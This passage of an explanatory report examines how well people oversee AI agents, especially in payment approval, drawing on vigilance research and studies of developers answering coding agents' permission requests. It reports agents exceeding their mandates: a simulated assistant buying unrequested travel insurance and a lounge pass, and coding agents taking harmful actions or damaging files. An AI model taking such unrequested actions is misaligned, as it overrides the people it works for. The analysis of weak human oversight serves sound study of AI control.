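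Rank matters as well. Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. An AI agent has no rank, but a junior manager may be just as reluctant to hold up a payment that a director has already approved.

An agent can prime both approvers at once. When its screen marks the carton invoice as matched, each manager has the answer before looking at any evidence, like the nurse who hears the dose read out. Payment approvers may find it even harder than nurses to check independently, because a nurse has the medicine at hand and can read its label, while an approver has to find the supplier's original email or contract.

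### Does a second person resist the machine?

Since both approvers receive their information from software, it matters whether two people are better than one at noticing when software is wrong. The psychologist Linda Skitka, who worked on this with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center, tested it with 144 students in a simple flight simulator. Skitka, in *Automation*, her final report to NASA, describes 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. (A journal version followed, Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*.)

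An automated aid prompted the students to respond to gauges and map points. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right, so correct evidence was on the screen throughout. In each pair, both students were responsible for monitoring, but only the "pilot" pressed the buttons. The "co-pilot" also solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

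On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Adding a second person made no significant difference to either figure. If both members of a pair had missed events at the average rate, independently of each other, the pair would have missed only about 0.6 of the six.

Skitka also tried some remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no effect, and neither did telling students they must verify every one. Students who learned about the two kinds of error beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 on average compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. These were students in a laboratory, and the co-pilot's arithmetic may have reduced the benefit of a second person. Managers also approve payments between other tasks, but they can usually pause, which the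 students could not.

Diffusion of responsibility could explain part of this result, but Skitka's study of pairs didn't measure effort. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, counted how often people cross-checked an automated system, alone or with a partner. People who expected the researchers to evaluate only the team made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Psychologists use the term "social loafing" for this reduced effort in groups. The reduction was large enough that two partners together did no better than one person.

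Other participants also had partners but expected feedback on their own performance. They checked about as carefully as people working alone, and their teams did find more failures. If a payment system records only that two managers approved, and neither manager learns which bad payments they let through, it is closer to the condition in which the second person didn't help.

### When a second check works

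The strongest evidence for a second checker comes from Cymek's 2024 experiments, in which people searched simulated mammograms for a letter E hidden among similar-looking Fs. In one experiment, a second person inspected the images after the first but could not see what the first had marked. People working alone found 39.8% of the targets, while pairs found 70.9% between them. The pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 over 320 images compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

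The results suggest that the inspectors' misses were close to independent. First inspectors found about 50% of the targets and second inspectors about 46%. If their misses had been unrelated, the pairs would have found about 73%, slightly more than they actually found. The inspectors had the original images, did not know each other's answers, and showed no sign of reduced effort. This was a laboratory task with a clear right answer, but it shows that people can come close to the independence the formula assumes when the procedure keeps their work separate.

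In the other experiment, second inspectors saw the first inspectors' marks. They spent significantly less time searching than the first inspectors, but found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. The pairs still did better than people working alone, so seeing a colleague's answer does not always ruin a second check.

The first checker's reliability seems to affect how carefully the second one checks. Cymek describes an earlier study in which people proofread a document after someone else. The second reader spent less time and missed more errors when the first had been highly reliable, but not when the first had been less reliable. This is a concern for payments, because a firm will normally keep an agent only if it is right nearly all the time.

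In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in images of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had supposedly inspected the boards and marked the defects. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session. Then the robot missed five defects. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, and students working alone found 4.2. In the formula, m is therefore about 15% for students working alone and 34% for those working after the robot.

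Both groups spent similar time on the task, searched similar areas of the boards and reported similar effort. The researchers suggest that people who followed the robot looked at the defects without fully taking them in. If approvers do the same, no one will be able to tell from a log of how long each manager spent on a payment.

The students and robot together still did better overall than students alone. The robot correctly marked 91 of the 96 defects, so a student who kept its marks and found 3.3 of the other five would reach about 98%, while students working alone found about 80%. A good agent with an inattentive approver may also let through fewer bad payments than a clerk with an attentive approver. But the bad payments that get through will be the agent's errors, which the approver is there to catch.

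### What independence requires

Approvers need separate evidence and should not be told the answer in advance. Cymek's 2018 experiment suggests that each approver should also expect to be held accountable for their own decision. Even when three people work separately, they can share a wrong belief about the software, as the Revlon error showed. At least one check should therefore cover the result, such as the total leaving the bank and the account it will reach, instead of repeating the preparer's reasoning.

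Two managers who read the same agent-written summary rely on the same evidence, even if they never speak to each other. Suppose they receive 20 bad payments in a year. Ten look wrong in the summary, for example because the amount is odd or the invoice is a duplicate. The other ten look fine because the agent copied a criminal's account number from a forged email and listed it in the summary as the supplier's. Each manager catches 80% of the payments that look wrong and none of those that look fine.

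One manager then stops 8 of the 20. A second manager who reads the same summary with equal care, without knowing the first one's decision, raises the expected total to 9.6. Their misses have a correlation of about 0.67, entirely because they read the same summary. Adding a third or fourth manager could never bring the total above ten.

Now suppose the second manager ignores the summary and compares each account number with one the supplier gave the firm before the forged email arrived. If that manager catches 80% of the false accounts and nothing else, the two managers together stop 16 of the 20. The firm still has two approvals per payment, and neither manager is more careful than before.

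## Why does scrutiny fall when almost every request is sound?

In the last example, the second manager catches 80% of the false account numbers. This assumes that the manager checks the five-hundredth payment of the month as carefully as the first, although nearly every payment in between was sound. Psychologists have good evidence that people struggle to do this, and have found several separate reasons, which firms tend to lump together as complacency. Four of these reasons matter for payments, and each should show up differently in an approver's work.

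- **The prevalence effect.** People miss a larger share of bad items when bad items are rare. The approver lets more bad payments through but also questions fewer sound ones.
- **Vigilance decline.** Attention drifts during a long, dull watch. The approver does worse late in a session and recovers after a break.
- **Habituation.** People respond less and less to a signal that keeps coming and never matters. The approver stops reading the request, but might look again if the screen changed.
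- **Automation bias.** People accept a machine's output instead of checking it. The approver misses most on payments that the agent has marked as matched.

### When bad items are rare

In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered images somewhat like those on an airport baggage screen. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff repeated the comparison in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asking people to spot a tool among photographs of everyday objects. Ten people missed 10% of the tools when half the images contained one, 19% when 10% did, and 31% when 2% did. The researchers had warned them that tools would be rare and told them to resist answering "absent" automatically.

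Volunteers have little at stake, so *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested expert radiologists at work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening workload. They added only one or two a week, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, so cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 scans in one session, so half the scans they saw had cancer. WBUR (2011) reported that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. Rarity may not explain the whole gap. The radiologists in the session presumably knew that no patient was waiting for the result, which could have made them more willing to flag a doubtful scan.

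Sawyer and Hancock (2018) report the experiment closest to business email compromise in *Hacking The Human*. Participants did a simulated clerical job with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Each person saw only three attacks at that rate, so individual scores were imprecise, but the pattern matched the image searches.

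Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which automation that stops most attacks makes the remaining ones rarer, so people become worse at catching them. The automation can still be worth having. Suppose software removes 18 of 20 bad payments before an approver sees them, and the approver's catch rate then falls from 50% to 30%. An average of 1.4 bad payments get through, compared with 10 before. The firm is much safer, but the old catch rate now overstates how much protection the approver provides.

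Any particular kind of fraud is rarer than fraud as a whole, which may also make it easier to miss. In Airport Scanner, a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage, 30 of the 78 items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* drew on millions of searches. Players also had less practice at recognizing the rarest items, so expectation may not be the only cause. Approvers have the same handicap with fraud from a supplier's hijacked mailbox, which most will seldom or never have seen.

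### The threshold for objecting

People can miss rare items even when they are still trying. Wolfe told WBUR that the radiologists' misses were not misbehavior, and signal detection theory explains how that can be true. The theory splits a checker's performance into sensitivity and a threshold. Sensitivity is how well the checker can tell bad items from sound ones. The threshold, which psychologists call the criterion, is how suspicious an item must look before the checker objects.

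Imagine that each payment arouses some amount of suspicion in the approver. Sound payments average 0 on this scale and bad ones average 2. Both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1, so some sound payments look odd and some bad ones look fine. The distance between the averages, here 2, is the sensitivity, written d′. The approver objects when suspicion exceeds a threshold t. It follows that

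catch rate = Φ(d′ − t)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−t)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z.

If 20 bad payments are mixed with 20 sound ones, an approver with a threshold of 1 stops about 17 of the bad payments and questions about 3 of the sound ones. If the same 20 bad payments are mixed with the 9,980 sound ones from the earlier example, an approver with the same threshold still stops about 17, but now questions 1,583 sound payments, or 94 for every bad one stopped. Most people would start to demand stronger grounds before objecting.

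| Threshold (t) | Bad payments stopped, of 20 | Sound payments questioned, of 9,980 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 1,583 |
| 2 | 10 | 227 |
| 3 | 3 | 13 |

Sensitivity is 2 in every row, so the approver who stops three bad payments can tell bad payments from sound ones as well as the approver who stops 17.

People may raise their threshold because they try to keep misses and false alarms about equal, according to *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search*. In the stack of 40 payments, this gives a threshold of 1 and about three errors of each kind. In the year's 10,000 payments, the threshold is just below 3, with 16 or 17 errors of each kind. An approver who makes 33 mistakes in 10,000 decisions could reasonably feel careful despite missing more than four-fifths of the bad payments.

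Whether a high threshold makes sense depends on what the errors cost. The cheapest threshold is

t = d′/2 + ln(k)/d′

where k is the number of sound payments per bad one, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm and divided by the cost of a miss. If both errors cost the same, k is 499 and the threshold should be about 4.1. The approver would be right to stop almost nothing. But suppose that a missed payment loses $48,200, like the carton invoice, and that questioning a sound one costs $100 in staff time and delay. Then k is about 1 and the best threshold is back at almost exactly 1, the level that suited the stack of 40.

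At that level, the approver queries roughly six sound payments every working day. The approver has to make those calls and hear suppliers complain about late payment, while the firm bears the losses from bad payments that get approved. The approver may therefore be comfortable setting a threshold that is far too high for the firm.

Experiments support the idea that the threshold changes while sensitivity does not. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity raised the threshold by a standardized 1.8, a very large effect in psychology, while the change in sensitivity was 0.13 and not statistically significant. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Small studies tended to report bigger shifts in the threshold, a common sign that weaker results went unpublished, so the true average shift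 may be lower.

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* that people searching images for a target gave up sooner on images without one when targets were rare. An approver who gives up sooner might glance at the payee and amount without opening the invoice.

### What the approver learns afterwards

People don't always object less when problems become rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed people dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end, and then only 10% did. When people learned after each answer whether they had been right, they began to call fewer of the in-between dots blue. Without this feedback, they began to call more of them blue. The researchers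 note that people have also become readier to call scientific experiments unethical as unethical ones became rarer, and that task is closer to reading an invoice.

So an approver who never learns whether their decisions were right might grow more suspicious as fraud becomes rarer. In searches of cluttered images, though, people without feedback usually seem to keep missing a larger share of targets when targets are rare, but the effect is weaker. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, and people still missed 31% of the rare tools.

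Payment approvers get lopsided feedback. If they question a sound payment, someone confirms within a day or so, perhaps irritably, that it was sound, but if they approve a fraudulent one, they may hear nothing for months, as happened at Mississippi Silicon. Lyu and colleagues gave feedback on every answer or on none, so their results do not show the effect of this mixture. It probably raises the threshold for objecting, since almost all the feedback approvers get is that an objection was needless.

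The low-prevalence effect has been hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including slowing people down and having two people search together, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms, as signal detection theory would predict for a lower threshold. In later trials, planting targets helped in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, but in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* it did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

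Rewards can help a little. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when finding them earned more than finding common ones, although rarity still mattered more than reward. A firm could apply the same logic by not holding approvers responsible for delays when they question a payment in good faith. Announcing that fraud is rising will probably help less. CREST, a British center for research on security threats, says that a person's long experience of how often targets appear outweighs both recent events and predictions.

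### A wandering mind

An approver can also miss a bad payment because they are thinking about something else. Research on vigilance mostly concerns signals that appear only briefly, like a blip on a radar screen. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening, the image stays until the checker moves on. A payment request also stays on the screen, and a manager can usually take a break. So declining vigilance should matter most for an approver who clears a long queue in one sitting.

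Dull work like this can still be tiring. In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer had people watch for signs of attack in a simulated cyber-defense job. They performed worse when attacks were rarer and when events arrived faster, and they reported a high mental workload. An approver could face both conditions if agents prepare more payments than clerks did and make fewer mistakes.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested whether inattention might explain the prevalence effect. They analyzed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a T among L shapes. The T appeared in 10% of displays for 27 people and in half for the other 33. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else.

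People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and the increase was larger for those whose targets were rare. The people with rare targets also reported more mind wandering on displays that contained a T. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, target rarity did little to help them predict who would miss a target. This surprised them, and they concluded that rarity probably causes misses largely through mind wandering but also has some direct effect.

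This does not fit easily with the idea of a shifted threshold. A higher threshold produces more misses but fewer false alarms, whereas mind wandering came with more of both. That looks like a loss of sensitivity, and Caruso and colleagues found no consistent loss of that kind across 29 publications. Dewis and colleagues also ran only one experiment, which used simple shapes, relied on people's own reports and did not control whose minds wandered. A firm would be unwise to redesign its approvals around it alone.

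The study does give a reason to doubt that longer review time means closer scrutiny. On displays with no T, people took longer to answer when their minds had wandered. An approver who spends two minutes on a payment may have read it closely or may have been distracted for most of that time.

Shorter sessions are the obvious remedy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also recommends rotating the people who oversee AI agents and training them to recognize fatigue. Dewis and colleagues suspect that their repeated question drew people's attention back to the task. If so, an occasional interruption might help approvers too.

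### The habit of approving

Habituation comes from sameness, so it can affect even a rested approver in a short session. If a request to pay a new account looks just like a request to pay a familiar supplier, and the right answer has been "approve" for months, the approver has little reason to read either one.

Mitchell and colleagues describe people who use AI agents answering one permission prompt after another until they stop paying close attention. Their position paper has no experiment of its own, and some of its evidence is software developers' accounts of how tedious they find the job.

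Fleck and Mitroff's experiment shows how automatic an answer can become even when the person is still looking. One group of ten people missed 31% of the rare tools. Another ten did the same search but had a key that reversed their previous answer. They at first missed 27%, about as many as the other group, but only 10% after using the key. Of their corrections, 94% were of misses, where they had seen the tool but had already pressed "absent".

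Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare, so hasty answers can't be the whole explanation for missing rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity may not be a general cause of high miss rates, because their volunteers answered in under three seconds on average, while radiologists take 30 to 90 seconds per scan.

A firm could imitate the correction key by holding released payments for an hour, during which the approver can recall one. This would catch slips that the approver notices, but it wouldn't help with requests that nobody read. For those, it would be better to ask for approval less often and to make unusual requests look unusual. A changed bank account could bring up a different screen that the approver can't clear with the usual click, such as one that requires the name of the person at the supplier who confirmed the change. If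 that screen appeared for every payment, it would soon become routine too.

### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

The three mechanisms described so far would affect an approver even if a clerk prepared every payment. A fourth, automation bias, depends on a machine doing the work. In the circuit-board experiment described earlier, a usually reliable robot missed five defects, and people who inspected the boards after it found fewer of those five than people who worked alone.

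Rarity can't explain that difference, because both groups searched for the same five defects. This problem therefore needs a different remedy than rarity does. Planting extra bad payments might make an approver more willing to flag payments in general, but the approver could still skip payments the agent has marked as matched.

Language models create a new source of misplaced trust because their explanations are well written. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. An agent's note that the carton invoice "matches the purchase order", with a link, has both features, but the account number may be false even if the link is valid.

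People reportedly agree with an AI system's decision more often when they see it before forming their own. So an approver should check the invoice and the supplier's stored details before seeing the agent's decision. In Skitka's flight simulator, reminders to verify had no effect, and even training students about the automated aid's errors did not help them notice events when the aid gave no alert. This is worrying for payments, where the dangerous case is often one the agent does not flag.

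People can also trust a machine too little and reject advice that is better than their own judgment. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. A 2026 study of breast screening, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, found both kinds of error among people who read scans after an AI system. In 1,760 readings, the human readers missed 45 cancers. The AI had also missed 32 of them. It had correctly flagged the other 13, but the human readers dismissed the flags.

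The 32 shared misses may reflect deference, or those cancers may have been hard to see. The 13 dismissals are clearer. The readers overruled correct flags, which shows that people don't always defer to a machine, even a capable one. This doesn't prove a general dislike of algorithms, because a second reader might dismiss a colleague's flag just as readily.

Most chief financial officers in the 2025 survey described earlier were not ready to let an AI agent initiate payments. They were giving an opinion about buying a product, though, and their distrust may not last through a year of approving that product's correct work. An approver who remained wary would make more needless calls to suppliers. More seriously, an approver who had learned to ignore the agent's warnings might release a payment after the agent had correctly questioned the sender's address.

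Accountability can reduce deference, or at least the loafing that Cymek found among partners who expected to be judged only as a team. Payment approvers face higher stakes than any laboratory can create, but those who never learn which bad payments they approved have no specific mistakes to answer for.

### From the laboratory to the payment queue

None of these experiments involved payment approvers, but the tasks resemble payment approval in that nearly every item is sound, the same answer is right hundreds of times in a row, and objecting takes more effort than agreeing. The clerical emails in Sawyer and Hancock's experiment are the most similar in content, and the breast-screening studies are the most similar in expertise and in the seriousness of a miss.

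Some of the differences suggest that the problem is worse in payment approval than in laboratory studies. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analyzed had targets in 2% to 5% of images, while the illustrative base rate for payments here is 0.2%. Volunteers also search for only an hour or two, whereas a manager may have approved payments for ten years without knowingly seeing a fraud. CREST's advice suggests that such long experience has a strong influence.

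Other differences could make the effect weaker in payment approval than in experiments. Caruso and colleagues warn that experiments with feedback after every answer may exaggerate the effect for jobs without such feedback. Approvers can also take minutes over a payment, leave it until later or ask a colleague, none of which a volunteer clicking through images can do.

The largest difference is that a forged invoice may look exactly like a real one, whereas the volunteers knew what they were looking for and anyone who looks at a tool among toys can see it. If an agent has listed a criminal's account as the supplier's and nothing else on the screen is odd, the approver's d′ for that payment is zero. Lowering the threshold to 1 would then stop 16% of such payments and 16% of sound ones, which is no better than picking payments at random. Calling the supplier on a number the firm already had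 would raise d′.

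## How well do people check the actions of AI agents?

Software developers were among the first people to routinely approve the actions of AI agents. Coding agents edit files and run commands on the developer's own computer, and many ask permission before a risky step. The developer can allow or refuse the step with or without reading the proposed command. Several studies from 2026 measured how people answer these requests. The studies are closer to payment approval than the image searches in the last section, because the approver is checking an agent's work. But most of them concern code, and no participant released a company's money.

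### One dangerous command among routine ones

The largest study comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

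The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. With this many testers, chance would move that figure by only about two percentage points. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more requests.

The testers missed 86%, far worse than in the image searches, where people typically missed about 30% of rare targets. One likely reason is that the searchers only had to look for targets, while the testers also had coding work to finish, which the requests kept interrupting. Mitchell and colleagues point out that anyone using an agent has to pursue their own goal and oversee the agent at the same time. A manager releasing supplier payments has less of this conflict because their own work rarely depends on the payment going out, though most managers fit approvals in between other duties.

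Approval fatigue probably explains some of the fall from 17% to 5%. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the researchers chose when to make the swap. If the testers who clicked fastest also got through the most requests, they would make up more of the late group, and part of the fall would come from differences between the testers.

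Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary requests, so it is hard to tell whether they were recognizing danger or just refusing something now and then. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of requests. If the testers refused ordinary requests at that rate throughout, a 17% catch rate early on would mean they could tell dangerous commands from ordinary ones to some extent (a d′ of about 0.9, compared with 2 in the earlier payment example). A 5% catch rate late in a session would mean they almost couldn't (a d′ of about 0.2). If they had instead stopped refusing ordinary requests by then, their threshold for refusing would have risen, and their judgment might have been intact.

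### What the testers added to the software

Anthropic gave the same 1,053 commands to auto mode, a language-model classifier that allows or blocks each action the agent attempts. The classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that it blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed 6 that a tester had refused. The other figures follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
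|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the classifier to allow a command before it could run would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so the 1,053 human decisions raised the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points.

The main reason is that the testers caught so few commands overall. Even if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught only about 16 of the 116 commands it let through. They caught 6, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. The commands that got past the classifier probably looked less alarming to everyone. The testers can't have been deferring to the classifier, because they were answering ordinary permission requests without a verdict from it. Someone who approves payments after a good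 automated check, and looks at the same text, may face the same problem. This overlap in misses doesn't show how much an approver would add by phoning the supplier, because the call provides evidence the software never had.

The 89% is more doubtful than the 13.6%. Anthropic published the comparison in the article that announced auto mode as the default, and it had a product decision to justify. Auto mode checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, so clearly dangerous commands are close to what it was designed to catch. It did somewhat worse on messier cases. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Auto mode missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded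 that the user had agreed to it.

A user would usually know better than software what they had agreed to. Some of those 52 actions were in the test set because an employee had refused them, so people do stop real errors in their own work. Anthropic described the classifier as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes systems, and its August article still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is sound if the reviewer is careful, but few of the testers reviewed actions carefully.

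People approving payments might do better or worse than these testers. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, whereas a manager who releases $48,200 to a criminal is named on the approval and may lose their job. That should make the manager more careful, although the managers at Medidata and Mississippi Silicon also had a lot at stake. On the other hand, the testers faced only one kind of fault, which anyone who read and understood the command could see, whereas a false account number looks just like a real one.

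If payment approvers did as badly as the testers, one approver would stop about 3 of the 20 bad payments in the earlier example, and two fully independent approvers would stop about 5.

### What an approval rate can tell a firm

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in everyday use, according to Anthropic. An earlier article put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve requests without reviewing them, but accepts that most of the commands are probably safe.

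If nearly every request is sound, even a perfect approver will approve nearly all of them. The table applies this to the year of 10,000 payments, 20 of them bad.

| Approver's behavior | Share of payments approved | Bad payments stopped, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 |
| Stops all the bad payments and nothing else | 99.8% | 20 |
| Stops 12 bad payments and questions 100 sound ones | 98.9% | 12 |
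| Refuses 3% of payments at random | 97% | 0.6 on average |

To judge its approvers, a firm has to know which payments were bad, because approval rates alone don't show who is checking. An approver who makes no mistakes and one who approves everything have approval rates only 0.2 percentage points apart, and the approver with the lowest rate isn't reading the requests. Anthropic's experiment is informative because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

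The 97% also excludes actions that users have arranged not to be asked about. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a request, and many of those rules are broad enough to allow almost any command. At some point, 62% have switched requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with requests switched off. Similarly, when a finance team raises its approval threshold to shorten the queue, its approval rate excludes the payments that no longer need approval.

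Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap is weak evidence about how well people review the actions they see, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and in some manual sessions a standing rule may have let the harmful command run before anyone saw it.

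Users treat plans very differently. Claude Code can propose a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these proposals. A plan usually explains in ordinary language how the agent will pursue the user's own goal, and the user is the best judge of that goal. The plan is worth reading, and rejecting it wastes little work because the agent hasn't started yet.

But users may reject a plan that contains no error, because they prefer a different approach or because reading it made them realize that they had asked for the wrong thing. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans contained a fault, or how many faulty plans users accepted. Even after reviewing a plan carefully, users may wrongly trust the agent to follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said.

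In payments, the closest thing to a plan is a mandate. The 39% gives some reason to hope that managers would argue about a mandate's limits more readily than about the 171 payments in an average Coupa batch, but it doesn't show that they would notice a loophole in those limits.

### Why people approve without reading

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that damaged or leaked files or had flaws that could let them do so. Failures in the user's review contributed to 105 of these. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode". The researchers attribute this to the hundreds of requests users would otherwise have to answer in a session. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information to judge it. A few reports involved both problems.

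More attention would not have helped much with those 31. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. The request doesn't show the script's contents, so the user has to guess what the command will do. A payment approver has the same difficulty with an account number.

These reports, like the court cases on payment fraud, cover only failures, so the 105 can't be used to calculate how often people catch harmful actions. The reports suggest that quick feedback is not enough to keep people careful. In 83% of the reports that showed when the user learned of the harm, the user noticed it immediately, while Mississippi Silicon took about two months to discover the fraud.

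For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

In the interviews, this sounds more like a response to being busy than like laziness. One developer felt that constant approval defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another had three hours to deliver a piece of work and decided "I'm not going to read anything". A third was wary at first but "stopped caring" after a series of similar requests.

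Many developers focus on requests that seem risky, with 77% checking more carefully when an agent wants to write or delete files or gain higher privileges, and 64% when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible use of limited attention if bad requests look risky or unexpected, but a forged invoice from a regular supplier may look like neither.

These self-reports probably overstate how carefully respondents read. Nearly half say they read carefully, while fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The two groups are different people, and someone can read a command carefully without understanding it. Still, the gap is a reason to be skeptical when 52% of treasury professionals rate senior sign-off "very effective" against email fraud.

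Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, since people may approve only because they are tired or facing a deadline. Suppose payment software relaxed its checks on a supplier because a manager had approved the supplier's last fifty invoices. If the manager had stopped reading after the tenth, the other forty approvals would not be evidence that the supplier was safe.

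### Supervising an agent that buys things

In two recent experiments, people supervised agents that shop. In August 2026, Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to oversee a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and errands (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). The assistant attempted 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11, and the other 7 went beyond what the user had asked for.

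One group of 34 people had to allow or deny each of the assistant's actions. They blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, but 12 people let the assistant add $12 travel insurance that nobody had requested, and 11 let it buy a $25 airport lounge pass.

A catch rate near 60% is much better than 13.6%, but much of the difference comes from the set-up. Each request described the action in plain language and gave the amount. Seven of the 18 actions (39%) were out of bounds, compared with 0.2% in the payment example. People made only 18 decisions, at about eight seconds each, so they had little time to get tired.

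Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, and many of them probably thought it was a good idea. Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, so the results mix people who failed to notice the overreach with people who noticed and didn't mind. Personal preference matters less when a manager approves a company payment, because whether a supplier is owed $48,200 is a question of fact.

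For a second group of 44 participants, a model let 8 routine actions through and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 unrequested ones. These participants spent longer on each request, about 12 seconds, but blocked only 53.9% of the unrequested actions. This result doesn't support some firms' hope that people will do better once software leaves them only the unusual payments, though the groups were small and the requests didn't explain why the model had passed them on.

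The remaining 35 people wrote their own rules in advance. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, they chose whether the assistant could always do it, had to ask, or could never do it. For spending, 31 of them chose "ask". Of the 31 who saw the lounge pass request, 19 approved it, and the group blocked only 39.6% of the unrequested actions. It isn't clear why they blocked so few. The group's rules determined which requests they saw, and Yan recruited some of its members later than the others. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. All three groups reported a similarly strong sense of control.

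Few people used the rules to decide anything, which matters for a firm considering mandates. A mandate that tells an agent to ask before paying a new supplier leaves the decision to whoever answers the request, however busy they are.

The other experiment measured speed. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people supervise simulated agents doing three kinds of task, including filling an online shopping cart from a list. The agent would make a mistake, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item, and participants had to find the wrong step and have the agent redo the work from there. The shopping tasks took 17% less time when the agent paused for confirmation partway through instead of only at the end. Across all the tasks, each check took 38% less time because there were fewer steps to review, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred having the agent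 pause partway through.

No money changed hands, and the reported results cover only time and preference, so it remains unclear whether smaller checks catch more errors. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, a far higher rate than in a payment queue. One participant considered adding groceries to a cart too trivial to check before the end, but the researchers had found that agents often failed at that task. Paying a regular supplier probably seems just as trivial to the person approving it.

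### Accountants and finance managers

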